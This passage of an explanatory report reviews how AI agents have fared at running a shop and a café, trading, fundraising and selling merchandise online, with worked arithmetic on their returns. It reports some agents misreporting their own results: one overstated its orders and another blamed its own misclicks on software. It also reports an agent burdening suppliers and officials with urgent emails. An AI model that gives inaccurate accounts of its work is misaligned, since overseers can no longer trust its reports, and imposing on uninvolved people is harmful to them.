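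Over the full three years the rent comes to $270,000, or 2.7 times Luna's seed capital. If the shop has to pay it, the $100,000 would run out in just over 13 months even with no other costs. So the shop needs to earn money quickly, and Luna's figures show how far it was from doing so. It estimated sales of $6,000 to $8,000 a month and was aiming for a gross margin (the share of the price left after paying for the goods) in the mid-30s. At 35%:

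gross profit = 0.35 × $8,000 = $2,800 a month

sales needed to cover the rent = $7,500 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $21,400 a month

sales needed to cover $14,300 of rent and wages = $14,300 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $40,900 a month

By this estimate, the shop has to sell at least five times as much to break even. The figures come from the shop's first few weeks, and sales may have grown since.

### The Stockholm café

The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which first used Google's Gemini. The company told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to the Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). Mona arranged electricity, internet, food permits and wholesale accounts, and hired two baristas.

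The café took 10,000 kronor in its first week and 44,000 (about $4,659) in its first two, according to Observer and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). More than a quarter of the two-week total may have come from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The first deal left Mona owing 300 coffees, which would cost money to make later.

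*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported after a visit that a screen on the café's wall showed its money had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) on 15 March to 18,486 kronor by June. This is a return multiple of 0.06 in under three months.

The starting sum of 300,000 kronor shown on the screen is uncertain. In May, Associated Press reported an original budget of just over $21,000, or about 200,000 kronor at PYMNTS's exchange rate. Either Andon Labs added about 100,000 kronor afterwards or the two reports count the budget differently. Mona also had to arrange a $13,000 deposit. If the deposit came out of the 300,000 kronor and is refundable, it still belongs to the café, and counting it raises the multiple to about 0.47.

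By the June visit, Andon Labs had switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told Nextgov/FCW that Mona now checked stock down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell more cinnamon buns. Most of the menu was unavailable that day, including cinnamon buns, which Mona hadn't ordered.

The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the tokens Mona used cost at least as much as the day's sales, even before rent, coffee or the baristas' wages.

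*Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14 that retells a visit that month, gives one likely reason. Staff were throwing away unsold pastries in the summer, so Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. This cut the waste to zero but also reduced sales. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

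Andon Labs must also have put in more money or paid some of the bills. On the morning of the June visit, the café lost 715 kronor before lunch. Losing that much every day would have used up the remaining 18,486 kronor in 26 days, but the café was still open five months later. An ordinary owner with the same results would probably have closed it.

| Trial | Model | Seed capital | Period | Human help | Return multiple |
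|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | About a month | Restocking and wholesaling | Below 1 |
| Later office vending | Not given | Not given | Since 2025 | Redesign of the system | Profitable, amount not given |
| Wall Street Journal machine | A version of Claudius | Not given | Not given | Not given | No profit |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Four months | Shop staff, approvals, corrections | 0.38 |
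| Stockholm café | Gemini, then GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor | Under three months | Baristas, technical help | 0.06 |

None of these results is close to a tenfold increase. Six months of sales at $8,000 a month come to $48,000, so Andon Market would miss $1 million even if its goods, rent and staff were free.

### Why they lost money

The mistakes that newspapers reported were mostly cheap. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and the baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, well under 1% of the loss shown on the café's screen in June. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, said needless supplies used up more than three quarters of the budget, but according to the Associated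 Press report he cites, much of the money went on one-time set-up costs. The Associated Press explanation is more plausible, since napkins and gloves cost very little.

Memory failures explain many of the repeated orders. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, told the Associated Press that once an old order falls outside the window, Mona "completely forgets" having placed it. Mona can then order more napkins with no record of the last 6,000. Luna's loss of its attendance policy was similar, and probably cost more because a closed shop can't sell anything.

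Some mistakes were failures of business judgement that a better memory wouldn't have prevented. Mona suggested cooking eggs in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Claudius didn't sell the Irn-Bru even though it could see the $100 offer. The decision to stop selling food in a café was also a failure of judgement, and it may be the most expensive mistake in any of the trials because it turned customers away every day for months.

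Customers caused serious losses only at the vending machines. Anthropic's staff and the Wall Street Journal's reporters could message the agent all day and had every reason to see what it would give away. Passers-by who want a coffee are less likely to try this, and the reports on the shop and the café don't describe customers talking their agents into large discounts. Luna's staff did take advantage of it, though. Barmann reports that the employee it later dismissed went out for snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval.

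The lease and the format probably did the most damage at Andon Market. If good management had doubled the shop's sales to $16,000 a month, gross profit would still have been only $5,600, less than the rent. The founders chose the lease, and they left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna. Some customers surely leave without asking the price. They have to pick up a telephone receiver to learn that a mug costs $28 or a bar of soap $10, according to a Times report relayed by the trade group Shop! Association.

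But Luna is partly to blame, because it chose the products and prices. Its tungsten cube costs the shop $162 and sells for $225, so the shop would have to sell 119 of them a month to pay the rent. With rent that high, a shop needs goods that sell in large numbers or carry high margins, and Luna's stock of candles and books about superintelligence may not include enough of either.

The agents also burden people outside the business. Mona applied for outdoor seating with its own sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. When Mona made mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". The café's accounts don't include the time other people spent dealing with these messages. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, argues that experiments like this take time from people who never agreed to take part, and that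 a human should approve messages that affect them.

### A stress test needs something to compare with

The founders say they opened the shops to find out where agents fail, and they have no plans for a chain. Petersson said on a podcast that the failures are fine because they show how far away full automation is. Backlund complained to Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are. He has a point, since Luna and Mona opened working businesses, hired people, negotiated with suppliers and obtained permits. No agent could do all this in 2023, and Suleyman's test requires many of the same steps.

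This defence explains why Andon Labs accepts the losses. The company also gets research and publicity from the shops, and Barmann calls Andon Market a marketing tool. But the founders gave Luna a profit target, and Petersson treats good results in vending as proof that agents can replace people. If the vending profits count as evidence about the agents' ability, the losses at the shop and the café should too, at least until someone shows how much of them a human manager would have avoided.

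Andon Labs could test how much of the loss was due to Luna by renting a similar shop nearby and giving a human manager the same $100,000, instructions and rule against price tags. If both shops lost about $60,000, the lease and format would be the likely cause. If the human broke even, Luna's management would account for most of its loss.

The comparison should include the manager's pay. Suppose the human's shop has $44,000 left after four months, before paying the manager $6,000 a month. The salary takes $24,000, leaving $20,000. If Luna's computing cost $2,000 over the same period and hasn't yet come out of its $38,000, it would finish with $36,000. Luna would then have $6,000 less than the human's shop before these costs, but $16,000 more after them. Anthropic made the same point about Claudius, saying that an AI manager only has to be competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases.

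Comparing one AI-run shop with one human-run shop wouldn't be enough, because a better location could easily outweigh a better manager. News coverage would also help the agent, since some people visit Andon Market only because an AI runs it. Andon Labs could reduce both problems by having a human and an agent take turns running the same shop, and a three-year lease leaves time for several turns. The company already plans to try new models there as they come out.

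Starting with vending machines would be much cheaper. An office could put identical fridges on ten floors, have agents run five and people run the other five, and compare the profits after a few months. That would test Petersson's claim that humans couldn't do much better.

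## How AI trading agents have done

Trading agents have no rent, staff or inventory to pay for, so they avoid most of the costs that drained Andon Labs' shop and café. They are also easier to compare, because several models can start with the same sum on the same day and trade in the same market. Most have lost money, and the few that made money fell far short of a tenfold gain.

### Alpha Arena's first season

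The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 launched on 18 October 2025. Six models each got $10,000 of real money to trade for 17 days on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. They traded *perpetual futures* on bitcoin and five other coins. These contracts have no expiry date, follow the price of a coin, and let traders bet on a rise or a fall.

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, software sent each model recent prices, indicators calculated from them, and the state of its account every two or three minutes. The model replied with an order to buy, sell, hold or close. With each new bet, it also had to give an exit plan, including one price for taking the profit and another for accepting the loss. All six models had the same instructions, and no person intervened. The models had no news, no web search and no history of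 their own trades beyond the positions still open.

The models could use leverage, which means putting down only part of a position's value, so that gains and losses are larger relative to the money put down. A position could be worth up to 20 times that money, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the maximum on 19 October, when it put down about $3,350 to control $67,000 of bitcoin. Bitcoin rose by 2.75% within a day, and the position closed automatically with a profit of about $1,840, or 55% of the money put down. Without an exit plan, a 4% fall in the price would have led the exchange to close the position at a loss of about $2,500.

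Sina gives these final returns, from which the balances and multiples follow:

| Model | Return | Final balance | Return multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,470 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,734 | 0.37 |

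Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,200, a multiple of 0.72. The balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced on 3 November differ for the four losing models. For example, ForkLog lists Claude at $5,799 and GPT-5 at $4,126. The two sets of balances may come from different times, but both have the same two winners and GPT-5 in last place.

In trial runs before the season began, Nof1 found that the models took quick gains so small that trading fees wiped them out. Leverage makes this worse because exchanges charge fees on the whole position. A 0.05% fee on a position 20 times the stake costs 1% of the stake, and the trader pays again to get out. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger bets, so some of the discipline the models showed came from Nof1's instructions.

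*Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (Liana, 2025), a post on a software company's blog, reports that Gemini made 238 trades and paid about $1,331 in fees. The fees were 13% of its starting money but less than a quarter of its loss, so most of the loss came from bad trades. The post wrongly attributes GPT-5 to DeepMind, so its figures need some caution.

The balances don't include the cost of running the models. Claude reviewed its bitcoin position 443 times in under 16 hours. At that rate, it would make about 11,500 model calls over the season. At a hypothetical two cents per call, those calls would cost $230, nearly half of DeepSeek's $489 profit.

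### Compared with doing nothing

Four of the six models did worse than leaving the $10,000 in cash. A harder comparison is with *buying and holding*, which means buying the same assets at the start and keeping them. If a trader makes 20% while the assets rise by 30%, the trader would have made more by holding them.

Sina points out that the season had no bitcoin benchmark for the same dates, but a rough comparison is possible. Bitcoin was at about $108,000 on 19 October. It would have had to rise to about $132,000 to match Qwen's gain, or fall to about $75,000 to match Claude's loss, the smallest of the four losing models. It came near neither price during the season, so someone who held bitcoin without leverage would have finished behind Qwen and well ahead of all four. This comparison covers only one of the six coins, and it is too rough to show whether holding bitcoin would have beaten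 DeepSeek.

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) compared the models with a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and about as often. He found no sign that any of the six models had done better than random trading. Halfway through the season, when two models had more than doubled their money, his program matched the leader in about 10% of its runs. A single short season is too little data to rule out a modest amount of skill.

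### The winner changes

Nof1 ran Season 1.5 for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded contracts that tracked the Nasdaq-100 index and six US technology shares, including Tesla and Nvidia. Each model entered four contests at once, with $10,000 in each. According to Sina, one contest had no special conditions, one imposed strict loss limits, one let the models see their rivals' balances and rankings, and one allowed more leverage.

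The $320,000 total shrank by about a third, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The overall return multiple was therefore about 0.67. Holding the shares without leverage would have done better, because losing that much would have required a historic crash and none occurred.

The best model was xAI's Grok 4.20, which ForkLog reports returned 12% on average and was profitable in all four contests. That leaves only two profitable results among the other seven models. Sina puts Grok's gain in the contest with visible rankings at 34.59%, which left it with 1.35 times its starting money. Grok's record is less impressive because it traded the same shares in the same two weeks each time, so one good guess about the market could have helped in all four contests.

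Qwen, the previous winner, was losing money by 8 December, as was every other model except Grok. Liana had attributed Qwen's first win to discipline because it made only 43 trades in 17 days. In the contest with visible rankings, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok made 158. How often Qwen traded evidently depended on the market or the prompt. Nof1 had already found that trivial changes in wording could alter how the models traded. Several models misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, despite notes explaining the order.

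Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 plans to let models search the web, think longer and take several steps before trading. It also plans longer trials and comparisons with buying and holding.

### Why a two-week gain is not a yearly rate

People often turn a short-term return into an annual one by assuming that it will repeat. A year has 26 two-week periods, so a gain of 20% every two weeks would multiply the starting money by

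1.2²⁶ ≈ 114

That would turn $10,000 into more than $1.1 million in one year and about $1.7 trillion in four. It is unrealistic to expect this from any trader, because markets change, large trades push prices against whoever makes them, and rivals copy strategies that work.

The same arithmetic gives equally silly results for losses. If GPT-5 had kept losing at its first-season rate for a year, its $10,000 would have shrunk to less than a thousandth of a cent.

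A few days can also change the result greatly. Claude was up 23% after 56 hours but finished down 31%. DeepSeek had more than $23,000 on 27 October, according to AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025). If the season had ended then, its multiple would have been 2.3 instead of the 1.05 it had a week later.

This matters for the tenfold test because Qwen's first-season pace looks nearly good enough to pass. Qwen would have to gain 22% in each of 11 or 12 consecutive 17-day seasons, which would take a little over six months, and one such season is no reason to expect even a second.

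### Other trials at live prices

Researchers normally test a trading strategy on old prices, but this doesn't work well for language models. A model trained on accounts of the March 2020 crash already has information about what a trader should have done that month. To avoid this problem, called *lookahead bias*, recent trials use live prices. These trials don't require real money, because a researcher can record what each trade would have earned without placing it.

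In *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from Hong Kong University's business school, ten models each started with $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test. They traded major currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks from April 2026. The announcement describes live market data but doesn't say that anyone staked real money. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus (1.10 times the starting sum) to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 (0.85 times).

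If Qwen had kept up that pace for six months, it would have had about $150,000. Its return was better than holding dollars, but the announcement doesn't compare it with holding the same mix of currencies, metals and shares. The announcement also lists Qwen as having the highest return in one place and Kimi K2.5 in another. Models that traded more or took more risk didn't reliably earn more.

HKU Business School found that the best models at reasoning and coding weren't necessarily the best traders. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found something similar with a larger sample, following 21 models for 50 days as they traded US shares and bet on events on Polymarket. Models that scored higher on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by whose answers people prefer, didn't necessarily trade better.

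The software around a model complicates these rankings. *When Agents Trade* (2025) addresses this by testing several agent designs, each with several models, on daily trades for two months. If a design does well with every model, the design is probably the reason. Agents in *AI-Trader* (2025) have to do more than those in Alpha Arena's first season, because they must find all their own information with tools before trading in one of three live market environments.

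Prediction markets test forecasting more directly. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. An agent that correctly judges the probability to be 70% can expect to make 10 cents per contract before fees. The market price is a natural baseline because an agent that agrees with it has no expected profit.

Polymarket took bets on Alpha Arena. Four days before the season ended, a contract on Grok finishing last cost 1 cent, but Ross had calculated a probability of about 9%. He spent $1 on contracts that would have paid $100, and lost it when GPT-5 came last. By his estimate, the bet had an expected value of about $9. One loss can't show whether that estimate was wrong, because it takes many bets to learn much about forecasters' accuracy from their profits.

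*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, which continuously asks models for probabilities on real prediction-market events. It scores their accuracy and calculates what bets based on their forecasts would earn at the market's prices. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has agents make their own trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, a similar exchange. On Polymarket they have to search the whole site for worthwhile bets, so an agent that forecasts well can still fail by choosing bets badly.

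AI models have lost money outside Nof1's contests too. ThinkAdvisor reports that Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The winner's result is therefore a poor guide to how an agent chosen in advance would do. Moran thinks most of the experiments are too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

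### What trading tests

Besides forecasting well, a trader has to decide how much to stake and stick to a sensible plan when prices move. In a benchmark by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple rule would have been right. Even a correct forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it, and a trader who stakes too much can go broke before the forecast comes true.

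Azhang told Bloomberg that models are good at research and at choosing tools, but bad at weighing the many things that move a share price. They also mistime trades, stake the wrong amounts and trade too often. The arenas may cause some of these problems. In Alpha Arena's first season, models couldn't learn from past trades, add to a position or reduce one. Moran expects the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, which has private research and trades more cheaply.

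Trading doesn't involve the product, suppliers and customers in Suleyman's 2023 version of the test. In Alpha Arena's first season, the models didn't have a browser or email. A model that traded very well there could still fail to keep track of its payments to suppliers.

### Would a trading win count as a pass?

A tenfold trading profit would meet Suleyman's January 2026 wording, and there are good reasons to take such a result seriously. Anyone can check the first season's trades on Hyperliquid's public record, and the people on the other side of each trade are trying to make money too. A trader also can't benefit from curiosity, whereas Andon Market does when people visit because an AI runs it. Ross is sceptical of the first season but thinks reliable evidence of a language model trading well would be important.

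One argument against counting profits from cryptocurrency futures is that an agent might have to do very little to earn them. With 20 times leverage, $100,000 controls $2 million of a coin. An agent could pass the test with a single decision if the coin rose 45%, which would bring a $900,000 profit, but a fall of about 5% before that would wipe out its stake. Futures trading also differs from a shop's sales because, before fees, traders' gains come entirely from other traders' losses.

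The objection is convincing for the 2023 version of the test. Under the looser wording, an agent that made the money by trading would pass, but the result would be evidence of trading skill only if the agent could repeat it in other markets and periods. The losses in Alpha Arena are also weak evidence about whether the same models could build a business.

Profitable trading agents may also be absent from public contests. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that once such agents start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". The owner of a profitable agent can earn more by keeping it secret than by entering it in a public test.

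## How AI fundraising and online-income agents have done

Agents that ask for donations or sell things online have to get strangers to notice them and give them money, whereas trading models can always find someone to trade with on an exchange. Since April 2025, the AI Village, a public experiment run by the website AI Digest, has had agents try both fundraising and selling. The agents have raised or earned small sums, with much of the money coming from people who were already following them.

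### Two charity drives

Each agent in the Village has its own computer and shares a chat room with the others, and anyone can watch online. AI Digest first told the agents to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes 30 days of this work, at about two hours a day. The team started as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o, and AI Digest later replaced all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with newer models.

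The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the effective work. It set up a page on JustGiving, a site that passes donations to charities, then ran a Twitter account and sent a press release. Reddit suspended another agent, o1, for being a bot, and several agents typed the subject of an email into the box for the recipient's address, according to AI Digest. They also spent hours writing plans and progress trackers for each other.

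Viewers could post in the chat, which both helped and hindered the agents. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an email address for a donor and tried to work out why the message wouldn't send, a viewer had to point out that the address didn't exist. Other viewers easily distracted the agents by asking for maths lessons in Spanish or a four-day itinerary for Warsaw.

The four agents raised about $8.27 per agent-hour over 240 agent-hours (60 hours each), or $33 for each hour the Village ran. Paying one staff member $33 an hour to watch them would have cost as much as they raised, even before computing costs.

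AI Digest repeated the exercise on the Village's first anniversary, 2 April 2026, with much more capable models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to an appeal by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), they collected for Doctors Without Borders through the donation site Every.org. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that they raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

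The agents built a 29-page campaign site, two games and a YouTube channel. But Tekofsky says in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) that most of their promotion went to other AIs. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

Tekofsky's main explanation for the drop is that people watching the agents were the main donors in 2025, and fewer watched in 2026. AI Digest had closed the chat to humans, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents also needed permission to contact people who hadn't contacted them first, as Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) told readers in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the drop was due to fading curiosity, but better models clearly didn't make up for a smaller audience.

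People still helped the agents after the chat was closed. One supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do, and reported broken links and a misleading thank-you generator. Nearly two weeks in, the agents had been celebrating because they thought the 2025 total was $232, and AI Digest had to tell them it was $1,984.

### Selling T-shirts

In June 2025 AI Digest told four agents to open competing online shops, with the win going to whichever made the most profit. They used print-on-demand companies, which make a shirt or a sticker only after a customer orders it, so the agents needed no stock. They had no advertising budget. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the official results after about three weeks:

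| Agent | Orders | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |
| Total | 44 | $979 | $255 |

The profit figure excludes the costs of computing and staff time. It averages about $5.80 an order, and at that rate a shop would need roughly 155,000 orders to make the $900,000 needed to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

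These figures come from the shops' own accounts. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a machine-written summary of the contest, credits Opus with 40 orders and says that Gemini never listed a product. But Opus had misread its dashboard, and o3 believed it had sold nothing. An agent's own report of its sales is therefore weak evidence, even when the agent has no reason to lie.

People did part of the work here too. The agents used a staff member's details to verify their accounts, and viewers solved CAPTCHAs for them. Viewers also made up a boom in squirrel merchandise, then one in Japanese bears, and Gemini redesigned its product to match. AI Digest eventually closed the chat to see what the agents would do without advice. In *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro blames its poor result on software faults, but the human editors note that most of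 them were its own misclicks.

The latest shop ran for much longer. On 6 July 2026 AI Digest gave each agent its own goal, and Claude Fable 5's was to maximise profit from a merchandise store. The store made its first sale within 90 minutes, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026). By early November it had around fifty products, roughly 20 orders and about $360 in profit, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, another machine-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors. If the agent kept to the planned schedule of eight hours a day, five days a week, it made about 50 cents an hour before computing costs.

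Most of the buyers were people Fable had already corresponded with. It wrote about eighty fables to go with its designs and answered readers' requests within hours, which won it loyal customers, but very few. When AI Digest asked the agents in August to check whether their work served their goals, Fable concluded that it had been "optimizing for craft and goodwill, not conversion".

### The donation experiment

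These results seem surprising given research on persuasion. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, found that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Software assigned each participant at random to a text chat with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the UK firm AppcoUK, or with an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The chats about donating typically lasted ten minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was human. Afterwards each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

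The canvassers knew the cause well, as AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The researchers also supplied part of Claude's strategy by telling it to concentrate on concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in an earlier study.

| Compared with the neutral chat | Extra donation per person | 95% confidence interval |
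|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 6.4p | 0.0p to 12.8p |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.2p | 11.3p to 23.1p |

The ratio of the two is about 2.7, or above three in a later revision of the paper. This ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from zero to double the estimate. The difference of 10.8p is more certain, with an interval of 6.4p to 15.1p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

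The neutral chats make this much better evidence than the Village's totals. Some participants would have donated whatever anyone said, and comparing against the neutral chats subtracts those gifts. The Village's $1,984 includes every donation, even any that people would have made anyway.

The experiment tested persuasion in typed conversation, and canvassers may do better face to face. They couldn't paste in prepared answers, so they had to type everything, while Claude replied almost at once. In the paper's political experiments, an AI held to human speed and length did no better than coached champion debaters. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on giving.

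### Finding someone to ask

Hackenburg and colleagues supplied Claude with willing listeners by paying participants about £12 an hour. Ten minutes of attention therefore cost roughly £2, and Claude raised an extra 17p for charity from it. This was sensible spending on research, but a fundraiser who paid that much for attention and raised only pennies from each listener would lose money on every conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that great persuasive ability doesn't mean unlimited reach.

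Agents have done badly at getting attention. In October 2025 the Village's agents built a tool to help people find out which poverty benefits they could claim, then emailed more than 50 charities and similar organisations about it. None replied, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). Donors in the 2026 drive gave a respectable $30 each on average, but there were only 17 of them.

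An organisation with a list of supporters can solve this problem for the agent. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes a "virtual engagement officer", an AI avatar that identifies itself as AI and writes to donors by text and email. Its maker, Givzey, says the avatar raised $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025. That is an average of $40,000 per institution, about 20 times the Village's best total. But the figure comes from the seller, and there is no comparison group to show how much those donors would have given in response to an ordinary letter.

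### HustleGPT and Truth Terminal

In two earlier cases that drew far more attention than the Village, most of the money came from people who had heard about the experiment. People still sometimes cite these cases as proof that an AI can make money.

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT", that it had $100 to turn into as much money as possible, and that he would act for it in the physical world. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, he also ruled out illegal activity and manual labour. GPT-4 proposed a website called Green Gadget Guru, which would recommend sustainable products and earn commission when readers bought them. GPT-4 had no tools of its own, so Fall registered the domain, built the site and paid the bills.

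According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed*, the first day's spending was $76.16: $8.16 for the domain, $28 for hosting and $40 for advertising. Fortune (2023) reported that Fall's Twitter following had grown from fewer than 4,000 to more than 96,000. The project attracted up to $7,700 in donations and investment, but the business failed.

None of HustleGPT's $7,700 came from sales. Investors' money buys a share of the business, so it isn't profit, and the donors were backing a story they had read on Twitter. Counting this money as profit would wrongly make the project one of the best results any AI has had, at 77 times the original $100. Soon after Suleyman published his test, Information Age pointed out that HustleGPT had outlined a strategy and drafted some copy, which he had said wouldn't be enough.

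Truth Terminal, the chatbot whose crypto wallet was worth more than $1 million on paper, began with a $50,000 gift from Marc Andreessen. It promoted a meme coin that other people had created. If supporters also gave it some of those coins, the coins' value when it received them should count as starting capital, which would lower its return multiple.

If the coin had fallen by 90% before anyone sold, a $1 million holding would have sold for about $100,000, which is twice Andreessen's gift rather than twenty times it. Working out how much Truth Terminal made would require a record of every transfer into the wallet, every sale and the final balance, as well as evidence of who had the power to sell.

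### Do gifts count as earnings?

If a viewer donates $50 because it is funny to watch a chatbot raise money for malaria nets, the charity still gets $50. Gifts to the agent itself also matter to anyone worried about self-sustaining AI, because the agent could use them to pay its running costs, whatever the donor's motive.

Gifts are much weaker evidence of business ability. In August 2026 someone hacked a Village agent's account on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. Other users sent the agent more than 5,000 units to make up for the hack, so its balance recovered without any good forecasts.

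Counting only sales doesn't fully solve the problem, because a purchase can effectively be a gift. When the shop accidentally offered T-shirts only in extra-small, one Village viewer bought one despite being unable to wear it. The San Francisco shop also draws some visitors because an AI runs it. This income is real, but it depends on AI shopkeepers being rare and would probably disappear if many agents ran T-shirt shops.

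A shop could measure its novelty income by showing half of its visitors a large banner saying that an AI runs the business, and showing the other half the same fact in a plain line near the checkout. If 2% of the first group bought something and 1% of the second did, curiosity would account for about half the sales to people who saw the banner. For donations, a simpler check is whether people give again after the publicity fades.

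### What to compare the money with

The return multiple is useless for most of these cases. The Village's fundraisers had no cash to start with, and dividing by zero gives no answer. It is more useful to ask how much was left after costs:

net amount raised = extra donations − computing − staff time − fees

"Extra" means donations that wouldn't have happened without the campaign. The result also needs a human benchmark, such as volunteers who collect for the same charity over the same hours, with the same publicity and the same limits on contacting strangers.

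Suppose a team of agents raises $2,000 in 60 hours, using $300 of computing and 20 hours of staff time at $30 an hour. The team nets $1,100. A team of volunteers raises $900 in the same time with only two hours of staff time, so it nets $840, which is $260 less than the agents. But if half of the agents' donors would have given anyway, the agents' net falls to $100, far less than the volunteers' unless most of the volunteers' donors would also have given anyway.

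These figures are invented, but they show why staff time deserves as much attention as the total raised. If the agents needed two hours of supervision instead of 20, they would net another $540. The comparison also changes if a charity can't find volunteers, because even one paid fundraiser at $15 an hour would cost $900 for the 60 hours, as much as the whole volunteer team raised.

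## Whether one tenfold return shows skill or luck

None of the shop, trading or fundraising agents came close to a tenfold return. If one turns $100,000 into $1 million, people will disagree about whether it was skilled or lucky.

Suleyman expected an AI passing his test to be a "seismic moment for the world economy". His defenders can argue that a tenfold gain in a few months is too large to be chance, especially if the agent had to design a product, negotiate contracts and run advertising to get it. Fortune reported that he told Bloomberg that planning over long periods is key to human intelligence, and growing a business tenfold would seem to require a lot of planning.

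Critics suspect that a single tenfold return reflects luck. A commenter on Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots* wrote that the few people who manage such a gain have existing wealth, criminal networks or luck. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) points out that founders who have made $1 million often start another company that fails, and asks how often the AI would have to succeed.

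The answer depends on how often an agent with no skill would pass. For an agent that simply gambles, this is easy to calculate.

### A gambler passes one time in ten

In a *fair game*, such as a coin toss that pays even money, players neither gain nor lose on average. Suppose an agent with $100,000 makes only fair bets, never borrows, and keeps playing until it has either $1 million or nothing.

1. One fair bet doesn't change the agent's average wealth. If it stakes $40,000 on a coin toss, it ends with $140,000 or $60,000, and the average is still $100,000.
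2. A series of fair bets doesn't change the average either. The agent can vary its stakes however it likes, but it can't see the next toss.
3. The agent finishes with $1 million with probability *P* and with nothing otherwise, so its average final wealth is *P* × $1,000,000.
4. That average must equal the $100,000 it started with, so *P* = 100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10%.

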